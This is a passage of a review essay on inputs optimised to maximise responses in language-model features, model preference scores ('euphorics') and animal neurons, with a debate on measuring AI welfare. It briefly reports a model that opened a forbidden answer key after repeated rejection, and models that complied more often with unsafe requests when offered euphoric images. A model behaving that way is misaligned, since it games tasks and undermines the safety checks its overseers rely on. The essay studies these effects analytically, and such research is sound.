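2. For each prompt, it uses the gradient of the score to shortlist 512 tokens at every position.
3. It makes 32 variants of each prompt. Each variant replaces the token at one random position with a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs the model on all 256 variants to get their real activations and cross-entropies.
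5. For each *λ*, it keeps the variant with the highest score. The same variant can win for several values.

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 for 300 rounds, testing 76,800 variants in about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. Every 30 rounds, it picks a *λ* at random and discards all but the best prompt for that value. This restart sets the search back at first, but within ten rounds the prompts are usually better than before. The search produces prompts ranging from fluent and weakly activating to garbled and strongly activating. They form a Pareto frontier, meaning that no prompt is worse than another in both fluency and activation.

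### A worked example of the trade-off

Thompson and colleagues list the prompts that EPO found for a neuron in layer 27 of Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. One of them, "wont get it. I think Jace is the best.", has an activation of −0.11. Replacing the final full stop with the letter "m" raises the activation to 2.27 and adds only 0.15 to the cross-entropy, so the score improves even at the largest weight, 10. The table gives the scores of the new prompt and two others at three illustrative weights.

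| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at *λ* = 0.1 | Score at *λ* = 0.7 | Score at *λ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wont get it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.27 | 3.37 | 1.93 | −0.09 | −4.46 |
| wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m | 3.02 | 4.13 | 2.61 | 0.13 | −5.23 |
| selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 4.59 | 7.35 | 3.85 | −0.56 | −10.11 |

Changing "best" to "surprise" adds 0.75 to the activation and 0.76 to the cross-entropy, so it improves the objective only if *λ* is below about 0.99. Switching from the "surprise" prompt to the poker prompt adds another 1.57 to the activation but 3.23 to the cross-entropy, so it improves the objective only if *λ* is below about 0.49. A *λ* of 0.1 therefore selects the poker prompt, 0.7 selects the "surprise" prompt and 2 selects the "best" prompt.

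A search that changes one token at a time easily gets stuck. If a useful word is two tokens long, inserting either token alone makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the search may never reach the whole word. In 60 runs on another neuron from different random starts, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

### Comparison with the strongest ordinary text

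Those 60 runs targeted neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, whose high activations occur mainly on phrases that introduce an example. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's prompts with the 64 passages that activated the neuron most in 500 million tokens of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. At a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the passages. Some prompts of similar fluency reached an activation of about 7, so the gain was probably around a fifth.

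This gain came with little loss of fluency, since 12-token extracts from the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 (standard deviation 1.1). The highest activation, 10.16, came from a garbled string with a cross-entropy of 8.16, about four standard deviations above that average. For a neuron in layer 3, the best passage reached an activation of 4.6 and EPO's prompts exceeded it, but it was unclear from the prompts what the neuron responds to.

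Both results concern single neurons, and the reference set was less than one per cent of Pythia's training text. One finding from EPO was that the misspelling "exmaple" activates the layer 10 neuron. People often make this typing error, so a larger sample of that text would contain it.

EPO did less well in a broader test on the residual stream, the list of numbers that the model keeps for each token and that every layer takes as input and adds to (5,120 numbers in Pythia-12B). Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in this space at each of seven layers and searched for text that moved the residual stream as far as possible along each one. With no limit on fluency, EPO outperformed the best text in 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they allowed only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, a limit that almost all text in the Pile meets, the best ordinary text did slightly better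 than EPO.

Later searches mostly target features learned by sparse autoencoders. These features are also directions in the residual stream. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) collects 205 of them from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to one token or a whole passage. To score a method on a feature, the benchmark takes the highest activation the method achieves with text whose cross-entropy is between 3 and 9, then divides it by the highest activation recorded for that feature in ordinary text.

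Graham and colleagues also tried two ways of letting EPO change more than one token at a time. In EPO-Assist, the language model GPT-4o is given the current prompts every 50 rounds and writes similar ones. In EPO-Inpainting, a model that can fill gaps in a text rewrites part of each prompt every 15 rounds, leaving the most strongly activating tokens in place. The comparison also included GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the search method that EPO extends, and GPT-4o writing prompts without EPO, from a description of the feature and its strongest examples. GCG ignores fluency. The table shows the results for 102 features from Gemma 2 2B.

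| Method | Average score | Features on which it beat the dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 97% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 95% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 95% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 69% |
| Dataset examples | 0.85 | – |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 17% |

An average score of 3 or more is not reliable evidence that activations reached three times the natural maximum. A dataset example should never score above 1, but one scored 35, so the recorded maximum must be far too low for some features. The percentages are more reliable because dividing two activations by the same number does not change which is higher. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60 per cent of the features and EPO-Assist beat it on 57 per cent, though the EPO-Assist result could be due to chance.

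The percentages still overstate how often fluent text exceeded the natural range. The reference set was only about ten stored examples per feature, and the benchmark left out roughly a fifth of these because their cross-entropy was outside the permitted range. Thompson and colleagues rightly set no such limit on their dataset passages. The cross-entropy ceiling of 9 also allows very odd prompts, since it is nearly five standard deviations above the average in the Pythia figures for short extracts.

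A method from November 2026 gives a lower figure, but its text reads much more naturally. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to write text for any direction it is given. The reward is the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the original model's residual stream at any of the last 16 tokens. The trained copy can then write a few sample texts for a new direction without a search.

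Eight texts were tried for each of 512 features not used in training. The best text activated the feature in 89 per cent of cases, and in 31 per cent of cases activated it more strongly than anything in 10 million tokens of web text. In a separate test, where the targets were directions taken from real passages, the texts were slightly more predictable to another language model than the passages were. Fluent text can therefore probably activate a substantial minority of features more strongly than anything in a modest reference set.

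The reward partly explains why the figure is not higher. A feature's activation is

*a* = max(0, |*w*| |*h*| cos *θ* + *b*)

where *h* is the residual stream at one token, *w* is the feature's list of weights, *θ* is the angle between them and *b* is a constant. The training rewards only cos *θ*, so it does nothing to increase the length |*h*|, which would also raise the activation.

A larger reference set would make the natural range harder to exceed, as it did for the goldfish unit. In the test with directions from real passages, each doubling of the web text, from 1.25 million to 10 million tokens, raised the best cosine similarity by about 0.025.

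### How well the searches work

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested in *ADAPT* whether the gradient identifies good token swaps. For 50 features of Gemma 2 2B, they took prompts from earlier GCG runs, generated new variants and checked which ones raised the activation. Among the variants GCG proposed, tokens the gradient ranked highly raised the activation hardly more often than lower-ranked ones, but they produced a disproportionate share of the largest increases. When they sampled replacements from the model's own predictions, they found many good tokens that the gradient had ranked poorly, often punctuation or formatting.

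The starting prompt mattered too. On a set weighted towards difficult features, starting from text written by the model worked better than starting from random tokens in 62 per cent of cases. Even runs from the same prompt ended at different activations, with a median spread of a fifth of the strongest dataset example's activation.

The ADAPT method is designed to address these weaknesses. It builds its first prompts by adding likely tokens one at a time and keeping the best results. It then alternates between token swaps chosen using the gradient and swaps chosen using the model's predictions. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that one early success cannot displace the others. In tests on 486 features, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 per cent of them and a higher activation than EPO on 78.6 per cent.

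In this comparison GCG beat EPO on 63 per cent of features, the reverse of the result in *ContextBench*. The two studies scored the methods differently. Cardoso and colleagues measured activation regardless of fluency, while *ContextBench* excluded most of GCG's output as too garbled. Cardoso and colleagues also took the best of six independent GCG prompts, whereas EPO's prompts tend to become variants of one another.

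In one test by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, EPO and GCG did worse than a search of ordinary web text. Each target was the direction of the residual stream at one token of a real passage, and the score was cosine similarity after subtracting an average activation. The best match in 10 million tokens of web text averaged 0.57, and a single text from the trained writer averaged 0.76. On 64 of the targets, EPO and GCG both averaged about 0.39, and EPO used 280 times as much computing time as the writer needed for 64 texts.

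The searches had optimised for the similarity before the subtraction, which put them at some disadvantage. The fluency penalty may also have been too heavy for EPO, because a cosine cannot exceed 1, but GCG had no penalty and did no better. The task also differed from maximising one feature because the goal, as in the EEG-guided loop, was to reproduce a natural response rather than exceed one.

Others have begun to apply these searches to broader targets. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026), for example, targets traits such as sycophancy. A search can also target a model's stated preferences, which the next section covers.

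### What the odd strings reveal

Some of the strings show how separate cues add up to a stronger response in a unit. The layer 10 neuron in Pythia responds to "example", "i.e." and "so if" separately, but it responds more strongly to combinations found with EPO, such as "ie example, if" and "example f.ie.", which hardly anyone would write. Tinbergen's striped rod combined features in a similar way. Cardoso and colleagues deliberately combined two features by searching for text that activates both a Marvel film feature and a magnet feature. The search produced a string containing "Stark magnet", which refers to the Marvel character Tony Stark. Some pairs cannot be combined, for instance when each feature responds only to its own particular token.

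Strings found this way can also be used to correct a mistaken description of a feature. For one feature in *ContextBench*, the dataset examples mostly mentioned recent celebrities, but EPO-based methods got a stronger response with text that named famous people from the past. Another feature had a misleading published description and responded mostly to the number 1. The searches revealed this, while GPT-4o followed the description and failed.

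Garbled text can still show what a feature responds to. Three raters, one of them an author of the study, scored how clearly prompts for 60 features showed each feature's pattern. For GCG's prompts, the ratings rose with activation (a correlation of 0.645), and prompts that activated the feature more strongly than the best dataset example were nearly all easy to interpret. Adding a fluency penalty did not improve the ratings. However, the raters had already seen an explanation of each feature and its strongest examples, which made the pattern easier to recognise than it would be to discover from garbled text alone.

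Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, examined what such strings consist of and how models process them. Their strings had a different purpose from EPO's. For each natural prompt *p*\*, they used GCG to find an odd prompt *p* that leads the model to continue in much the same way. The search made this quantity as small as possible:

*d*(*p*\*, *p*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [ln *P*(*c*ᵢ | *p*\*) − ln *P*(*c*ᵢ | *p*)]

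Here *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are continuations that the model generated after the natural prompt, and *P* is the probability it assigns to each. The group did this for 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters and for a small model of their own, which used whole words as tokens and was trained on children's stories.

To measure a token's influence, they deleted it and calculated *d* between the full prompt and the shortened one. A single token usually had far more influence than the rest. For example, one string for the story model, beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles", replaced a sentence about Tom playing in the grass. Deleting the string's final full stop gave a *d* of 16.2, while deleting "Bee", the next most influential token, gave 2.8. Nouns were the most common kind of token overall, but punctuation was often the most influential.

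Natural prompts, like optimised strings, relied on a few tokens, many of them nouns or punctuation. In the original sentence, deleting the full stop gave 14.8 and deleting "Tom" gave 7.7. A final punctuation mark has great influence in any prompt because a language model predicts the next word from its state at the last token.

Melamed and colleagues could check the training text of two models, and in both, the odd prompts used tokens that were rarer in training. They suggest that the models learned these tokens less thoroughly, which gives the tokens stronger effects during the search. A simpler explanation may account for part of this. Most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, and a search that ignores fluency does not specifically remove rare tokens that make little difference.

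The group then compared how the models process odd and natural prompts. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds apart using a small number of activations at the last token, but it did little better than chance at telling two sets of natural prompts apart. When the researchers set the most distinctive activations to zero, the predictions for odd and natural prompts changed by similar amounts in most layers, so in those layers the predictions for odd prompts did not depend more heavily on these activations.

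In models trained to follow instructions, each odd prompt and its natural counterpart looked similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. The final convergence is expected, because the search selected strings that produced the same output as the natural prompt. Geirhos and colleagues found a comparable late convergence between optimised images and photographs of the same category. A string optimised for a unit in a middle layer is not selected to match the output of a natural prompt, so its processing need not converge with that of ordinary text.

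Fluent optimised text can also mislead by covering too little of what a feature responds to. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe features from either their trained writer's texts or ordinary passages, then used each description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. They identified 38 per cent of the activating passages using descriptions based on the optimised texts, compared with 71 per cent using those based on ordinary text. The optimised texts for a feature resembled one another more than the ordinary passages did, but choosing a more varied set did not close the gap.

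## Inputs optimised for what a language model says it prefers

A search can also optimise inputs for a language model's answers to questions about its preferences, which depend on the whole model rather than a single unit. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren, Kunyang Li and colleagues, describes inputs optimised this way, called euphorics. Here, "prefers" means only that the model picks an option when asked to choose.

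The group uses these choices as one measure of functional wellbeing, which it defines as behaviour that would indicate positive or negative welfare in a being with clear moral status. It also asks models to rate their own state from 1 to 7, and records behaviour such as ending a conversation early. It takes no position on whether current models are conscious.

### From choices to scores

The group gave models many pairs of experiences and asked which they preferred. One pair set helping a user to write a medical-school acceptance letter against helping a user to fabricate an insurance claim. They then fitted a score, or utility, to each experience so that the scores matched the choices. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for such data, shows how this can work. If options A and B have scores *u*_A and *u*_B, then

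probability of picking A = 1 / (1 + exp(*u*_B − *u*_A))

When A scores 1 point higher than B, the model should pick A 73 per cent of the time. A gap of 3 points gives 95 per cent, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3 per cent. An option that already wins nearly every comparison can therefore gain many more points while the model's choices hardly change. Adding the same number to every score changes none of the predicted choices, so choices between experiences cannot by themselves show where good experiences end and bad ones begin.

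The Center for AI Safety reports a zero point that separates positive experiences from negative ones. Models' behaviour gives this some support, because models that could end a conversation did so much more often when the experience had a very low score. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it lists scores from +2.30 for a user's positive personal reflection to −1.63 for an attempted jailbreak, in which a user tries to get round the model's safety training. Coding scored +0.70, tedious tasks −0.33 and a user in crisis −1.34.

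The group tested 56 models and found that the measures agreed more closely in larger ones. They take this as a sign that the measures reflect a common property. Larger models may also answer any questionnaire more consistently, which could explain some of the agreement.

### Euphorics as text, images and soft prompts

The group made text euphorics with reinforcement learning, in which a program generates candidates and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earn a high reward. The reward came from a model's preference for the text in a hypothetical comparison. The results are readable, unlike many strings found by swapping tokens. One made for Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, lists sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread, soft grass, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea.

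The image euphorics are 256 by 256 pixels. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), an outside account of the paper, explains that each search begins with random noise and takes 500 gradient steps. The question stays the same while the program changes the pixels to make the model more likely to prefer the image.

A soft prompt is a sequence of embeddings that a search adjusts freely, without converting them back into tokens. This avoids the main difficulty of optimising text, but nobody can type a soft prompt, so only someone who runs the model can insert one. Soft prompts also lie outside the range of natural inputs from the start, so a high score for one is weak evidence of what a model would prefer among inputs it could ordinarily read.

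### How strongly models responded

In one search on the version of Qwen 2.5 72B that accepts images, the score began at about −2, passed the best natural image's score at around step 75 and levelled off near +4.5. The final score is not directly comparable with Gemini's +2.30, because each model's scores come from its own choices.

Models ranked 644 text descriptions and 30 images together. Euphoric images ranked above 97 to 100 per cent of the texts, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". An image at the lower end of that range still ranks below about 19 texts, so it does not exceed the maximum for text. The reference set is small, but it deliberately includes extremely good news, which a random sample of text would rarely contain.

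The images also changed other measures. The table combines figures from *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* with a result that Ren described to *Fortune* (Gioino, 2026, *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*).

| Measure | Change with euphoric images | Did the search optimise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score in one search | About −2 to about +4.5 | Yes |
| Self-reported wellbeing, from 1 to 7 | 5.3 to 6.5 | No |
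| Sentiment of open-ended answers | Up by 0.48 | No |
| Ending the conversation | Less likely | No |
| AI Wellbeing Index | 79.3% to 96.3% | Not directly |

The index is the share of conversations in a fixed set that do not produce a confidently negative experience. It draws on the same measures of wellbeing, so the self-reports and the sentiment are stronger evidence of a wider effect.

Euphoric images did not meaningfully lower the model's performance on five standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, conversation, instruction-following and coding. A general breakdown in the model's processing therefore probably does not explain the high scores.

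The group also tested whether models would learn to seek out the images. A model chose repeatedly among four options that looked alike and saw an image after each choice. One option led to euphoric images, and the others led to good natural images, poor natural images and images optimised for a low score. After four rounds in which it had to try every option, the model could choose freely. Over 100 rounds, three Qwen models chose the euphoric option 61, 82 and 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

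The researchers compare this to addiction. The result shows that the preference extends beyond a single question, since the model had to learn which option led to which images. However, any consistent chooser would return to the option it ranks highest. A closer test of addiction would be to make the model give up more and more to choose the euphoric option, or to take that option away and see what the model did next.

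In another experiment, the group offered models euphoric images as a reward for carrying out unsafe requests. The models complied more often than when threatened with a low-scoring image, but the effect was usually no more than 10 percentage points and mostly below 5.

An image optimised for one model had little or no effect on another, so anyone using such images would have to optimise one for each model.

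### Preferring a text to a human life

The Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 20* reports that models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life, in settings the Center calls contrived. It also reports that models preferred a description of a cosy afternoon to curing cancer. The Center treats such choices as evidence that models have preferences alien to human values, and warns that blindly maximising those preferences is unlikely to lead to outcomes people want.

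The choices may also show that the score stops being meaningful at its extremes. The answers are measured responses, but they measure only stated preference. A search can push stated preference far beyond its natural range without doing the same to whatever the preference is supposed to indicate. Nobody's life depended on the answer, and a model might answer differently if asked which outcome it would bring about rather than which it preferred.

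Stated preferences are also a poor guide to how hard models work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes tests in which language models wrote persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. The quality of the work changed significantly when the prompt urged the model on, gave it a relevant role to play or offered a harmful outcome. Offering an outcome that the model preferred in choice tests did not reliably make any model's work better or worse. The models had not already reached their limit, because a simple prompt easily improved on their work. Euphorics score much higher than ordinary outcomes and might still have an effect, which a similar experiment could test.

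### Why the images may be exploits

The euphoric images look like coloured static to people, but models described them as kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces, a woman holding a laughing baby, or a Buddha in a garden with a rainbow. One objection is that the images exploit the preference question the way fooling images exploit a classifier. Such manipulation is possible, since Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that optimised images can shift a multimodal model's preferences among responses.

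The images' failure to transfer between models fits this objection. If they showed something that language models generally prefer, they should raise the scores of more than one model. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* suggests instead that they depend on patterns of judgement specific to each model. A pattern that no other model shares could be either a real preference or an accident of training, and it is hard to tell which.

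The models' descriptions suggest that the part of the model that processes images may turn the noise into something close to its usual representation of kittens and rainbows. The model would then be wrong about what the image shows, but its preference could be ordinary. Alternatively, the noise may act on the preference more directly and produce the pleasant descriptions as a side effect. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could make a realistic picture of everything the model reports seeing. If the picture scored as high as the noise, misrecognition would explain most of the result.

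Optimised images can influence choices without looking like noise. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) used an image-generating model to edit pictures of products, job candidates, houses and hotels, and optimised the edits through forced choices between the pictures. The edits significantly affected the decisions of nine leading models. People can get some idea of what influenced the models by looking at these pictures, which is much harder with noise.

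### Whether the other measures answer the objection

Ren and colleagues reply that self-reports and sentiment also changed, even though the search used only forced choices. They take this as evidence that the measures share an underlying construct. Ren told *Fortune* that the results suggest wellbeing is a "robust" construct.

The reply rules out an image that merely makes the model answer "A" instead of "B", but it is weaker against the possibility that the model misrecognises the image. A model that mistakes static for a laughing baby and a rainbow should also write more cheerfully, give itself a higher rating and be less likely to end the conversation. These measures could all depend on the same mistake, even though the search did not optimise them.

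In *Position*, Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject AI welfare measurement altogether, calling it "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that it is indifferent to whether its claims are true. They argue that training shapes both a model and the signs by which researchers judge its welfare, so ordinary development decisions can create or remove the evidence. They also argue that welfare measures have no outside check. A model that lacks a capability eventually fails at real work, but no comparable failure reveals that a welfare measure is wrong. Euphorics strengthen the first argument because they show that an experimenter can produce the signs of high welfare in a few hundred gradient steps without retraining the model.

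Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, answer that a functional state needs no hidden feeling behind it. Researchers may attribute such a state to a model if doing so helps to explain and predict its behaviour. They propose three tests:

1. Independent measures, including expressed emotion, self-report, internal activity and behaviour, should move together.
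2. The state should predict behaviour in settings very different from the one that produced it.
3. If training has changed the state, the trained model should still differ from the original when both continue the same conversation. Otherwise, training may have changed only the tone of its writing.

Euphoric images partly pass the first test, since choices, self-reports, sentiment and the ending of conversations all changed in the expected direction. But these are all outputs, and a measurement of the model's internal activity would be more independent. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov found one candidate, the "functional welfare axis", which is a direction in a model's activity that reinforcement learning in a maze strengthens. Shifting the activity along this axis changes the model's confidence, how often it backtracks and how often it refuses harmless requests. In *How's it going?*, an online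 discussion of that work, one of the researchers says they have not tested the axis very broadly outside its original setting.

The evidence on the second test is thin. The lower rate of ending conversations is the most promising result. The experiment with unsafe requests used the image as a reward or a threat, so it mainly tested the model's attraction to the image again, and the effect was small. The third test does not apply directly, because euphorics leave the weights unchanged, but its reasoning is still useful. A model's cheerful answers become part of the conversation and could raise its next self-report. An experimenter can avoid this by asking for the self-report before the model has written anything else.

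Jhaveri and colleagues' own experiment shows how hard the tests are to pass. They rejected answers from Gemma 3 27B. After four rejections of its replies to ordinary requests, another model rated its frustration 4.25 points higher on a 10-point scale than in matched conversations without rejection. Every measure moved towards distress, but which setting was worst depended on the measure. On impossible puzzles, the internal sign of frustration did not change significantly, even though the judging model rated the replies as highly frustrated. The researchers conclude that the model probably has a family of related states rather than a single one, and they count the first test as only partly passed.

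Movement in the same direction is therefore an easy test to pass. A stricter test of euphorics would check whether the images with the highest preference scores also produce the highest self-reports and the fewest ended conversations.

Rejection did affect behaviour in a new setting. After seven rejections, Gemma misbehaved in 65 per cent of trials, compared with 49 per cent after seven neutral replies. Almost all the increase came from the model opening an answer key it had been told not to use. But the model was no worse at correcting arithmetic errors, and slightly shifting its activity towards desperation did not reproduce the misbehaviour, so the second test was only partly passed too.

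Jhaveri and colleagues' definition creates a further difficulty for euphorics. They count a disposition as functional welfare only if it varies with the model's representation of how well it is doing relative to its goals. An image of static does not help a model finish its task, so if the image makes the model represent itself as doing better, that representation is false. If it does not, its effect does not count as functional welfare. Ren and colleagues use the broader definition, which requires only the behaviour.

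*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* turns this concern into a requirement that an intervention must not damage a model's ability to register success and failure. The rise in the AI Wellbeing Index does not show whether the images met this requirement. The share of conversations with a confidently negative score fell from about 21 to 4 per cent, although the conversations were the same. The images may have improved the model's bad experiences or made it less able to tell them from good ones.

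The five standard tests do not resolve this, because a model can solve problems well and still overlook its own mistakes. When Jhaveri and colleagues trained Gemma towards a joyful character, its frustration under rejection fell by 2.11 points, but it caught about 25 per cent of planted errors, down from 41 per cent. Researchers could check for the same effect by planting errors in the work a model does after seeing a euphoric image.

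An earlier paper, *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), compared what models said they preferred with how they behaved, and found that agreement varied between models and conditions. Responses also changed when the set-up was altered, and the researchers were uncertain whether their methods measured welfare at all.

The philosopher Jeff Sebo told *Fortune* that apparent feelings might belong to the system, or that the system might be "playing a character", representing what a helpful assistant would feel. Better agreement between measures would not settle which is true, because a consistently played character would also give matching choices, self-reports and behaviour. Sebo recommends taking functional wellbeing seriously but not yet literally.

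### Dysphorics and the case for restraint

Ren and colleagues also made dysphorics, inputs optimised to be what a model least prefers. Models ranked dysphoric images below 99 per cent of the text descriptions, including one of an asteroid destroying the Earth. After models were shown these images, their writing turned bleak, and one answered a question about the future with only the word "grim". The share of confidently negative experiences also nearly tripled.

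The group used dysphorics to check that their measures could move in both directions. They advise against scaling up such work by default, and against further research without strong community support, because it is uncertain whether models have morally relevant experiences. Ren said that making images to induce misery would be "quite wrong" if the models were conscious.

This advice is worth following even though what the images do is still disputed. If the images only exploit the scoring, researchers who avoid dysphorics lose some evidence about their measures. But if the scores reflect something that matters morally, making dysphorics in large numbers could do serious harm. Researchers can study many of the open questions with euphorics alone, including whether the images cause misrecognition, whether they change internal activity and whether a model still notices its own mistakes.

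## Whether a stronger neural response changes perception or behaviour

Tinbergen's striped rod made gull chicks peck more, and oystercatchers tried to sit on giant eggs. Most experiments with images optimised for neurons have measured only the activity of a cell or brain region, not whether the images changed what the animal or person saw, chose or liked.

### One neuron among many

Later brain areas act on the combined activity of many neurons. As a simple illustration, suppose that a decision depends on a weighted sum of firing rates,

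*D* = *v*₁*r*₁ + *v*₂*r*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*r*ₙ = *v*·*r*

where *r*ᵢ is the rate of neuron *i* and *v*ᵢ is how much that neuron counts. If 1,000 neurons fire at the same rate and count equally, an image that doubles the rate of one of them changes *D* by only 0.1 per cent. An image that raises every rate by 5 per cent changes *D* by 5 per cent, although no neuron need leave its natural range.

Some neurons may also have a negative weight in the decision. If *D* = *r*₁ − *r*₂, an image that adds 100 spikes per second to both neurons leaves *D* unchanged. In general, a change Δ in the rates, however large, has no effect on *D* if *v*·Δ = 0. Real decisions are unlikely to be this simple, and the brain may give extra weight to very active cells. But because a large change in firing could leave a decision unchanged, firing and behaviour need to be measured separately.

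### Images that excite face cells without looking like faces

In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used XDREAM to evolve images for neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex (IT). Of these images, 39 were for neurons that responded more than three times as strongly to faces as to other objects. These face neurons responded about as strongly to the evolved images as to photographs of faces. One neuron fired 64 spikes per second above its baseline for the evolved images and 26 for human faces. Four example neurons responded more strongly to the evolved image than to any natural image tested.

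The group then asked people whether each image contained a face, and to rate how face-like it was from 1 to 5.

| Images | Answers that a face was present | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

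People recognised most of the faces the generator had redrawn, so its style does not explain the low scores. Among natural images, face neurons tended to fire more for those that people rated as more face-like (an average correlation of 0.44), but this relationship did not hold for the evolved images.

Bardon and colleagues conclude that face neurons respond to visual features that are common in faces, rather than to faces as a category. Part of the explanation may also be that the search evolved each image for one neuron, so other face neurons may have responded to it much less. In addition, the neurons belonged to monkeys and the observers were human, and a monkey might see a face where people do not.

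*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports a similar result from recordings in eight monkeys. Face cells responded more to objects that happen to look like faces than to matched objects that do not, but people's ratings of how face-like the objects looked did not explain the cells' activity. A weighted sum of the responses, like *D* above, predicted the ratings only weakly.

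### Small changes that alter what people report

Researchers can also start from perception and leave the neurons unmeasured. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used artificial networks to make small changes to photographs, then tested whether people still recognised the animals in them. For a photograph *x*, the program looked for the change *δ* that

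minimises *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *t*) subject to |*δ*| ≤ *ε*

where *f* is the network, *t* is the category that the image should appear to belong to, and *L* is large when the network gives that category a low probability. The limit *ε* is the pixel budget. In another version, the program only had to drive the network away from the correct category.

The main results used a budget of 30. Each image had 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, so two images could be at most 388 apart. Two typical photographs were about 130 apart. A budget of 30 let pixel values change by up to 7.7 per cent of the range from darkest to brightest, on average (root mean square). Random changes of this size do not stop people recognising an object.

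The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories, such as dog, frog and crab. Alterations made using a network trained to resist small, misleading changes led people to choose a different category from the original about 90 per cent of the time. When these alterations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent expected by chance. Changes of the same size made using an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Blending in a photograph of the target category within the same size limit also had almost no effect.

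The disruption was about equally strong at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it did not depend on brief viewing. People still needed a change about twice as large as a second robust network did to lose the same amount of accuracy.

Participants had to choose one of the nine animals even if the image looked like none of them. When the search started from random noise, they chose the target 70 per cent of the time, although Gaziv and colleagues note that many of these images were unconvincing for some targets. Participants may therefore sometimes have chosen the target because it fitted best, without clearly seeing that animal. The experiment shows that optimised images can redirect human choices, but it recorded no neurons, so it cannot show that an unusually strong neural response caused the redirection.

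### Why robust training gives useful gradients

Robust training, also called adversarial training, adds an opponent to the ordinary procedure. For each photograph, a program first searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, and the training step then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. The objective is to

minimise over the weights: average of max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with |*δ*| ≤ *ε*

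where *y* is the correct category. For their most effective network, Gaziv and colleagues used a training budget of 3 and let the opponent take seven gradient steps per image.

A made-up example shows how this alters the gradient. Suppose two features separate dogs from frogs. A coarse feature, such as overall shape, averages +5 for dogs and −5 for frogs but is misleading for a few images. A faint texture is always +0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for frogs. An ordinary network can reach perfect accuracy by relying on the texture. The gradient then points along the texture, and changing the texture by just over 0.5 switches the network's answer from "dog" to "frog" with no visible difference in the image.

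An opponent with a budget of 3 can reverse the texture in every image, so a network that relies on texture does badly in robust training. The same budget lowers a typical dog's shape score only from 5 to 2, which still indicates a dog, so the network learns to rely on shape. A later search can change the network's answer only by altering the shape, which people also use.

This training uses no information about human vision, so the match with people is an experimental finding and isn't guaranteed. The training budget also matters. Changes designed using networks trained with a budget of 1 affected people less, and those designed using networks trained with a budget of 10 disrupted people's answers less for a given amount of change. Gaziv and colleagues do not claim that human vision becomes robust in the same way.

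### Pushing a population in a chosen direction

The same laboratory then used a robust network to try to change the activity of recorded sites in IT in a chosen pattern while a monkey looked at ordinary pictures (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*). They ran six experiments in three monkeys, typically with about ten sites in each. On the first day, they recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted an encoding model and used it to alter new photographs. On the second day, they showed the original and altered versions in random order, about 40 times each.

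If *r*(*x*) lists the responses of *n* sites to an image, the alteration changes them by Δ = *r*(*x* + *δ*) − *r*(*x*). The experimenters chose a target direction *u*, a list of numbers of length 1 that says how much each site should change relative to the others. They then measured

intended change = Δ·*u*

side effect = |Δ − (Δ·*u*)*u*| / √(*n* − 1)

They expressed both in units of *σ*, the standard deviation of responses to natural images, after a transformation that removed differences in range and correlations between sites. About 4*σ* covers the usual range from weakest to strongest response.

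The simplest target was to raise the response at one site without changing the responses at six others, which Bashivan and colleagues had attempted in V4 with synthetic images. The average gains at three sites were 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5*σ*, but the raw firing rates were more mixed.

| Site | Range for 50 original photographs (spikes per second) | Average for altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 | 514 |
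| 2 | 78–223 | 252 |
| 3 | 27–164 | 152 |

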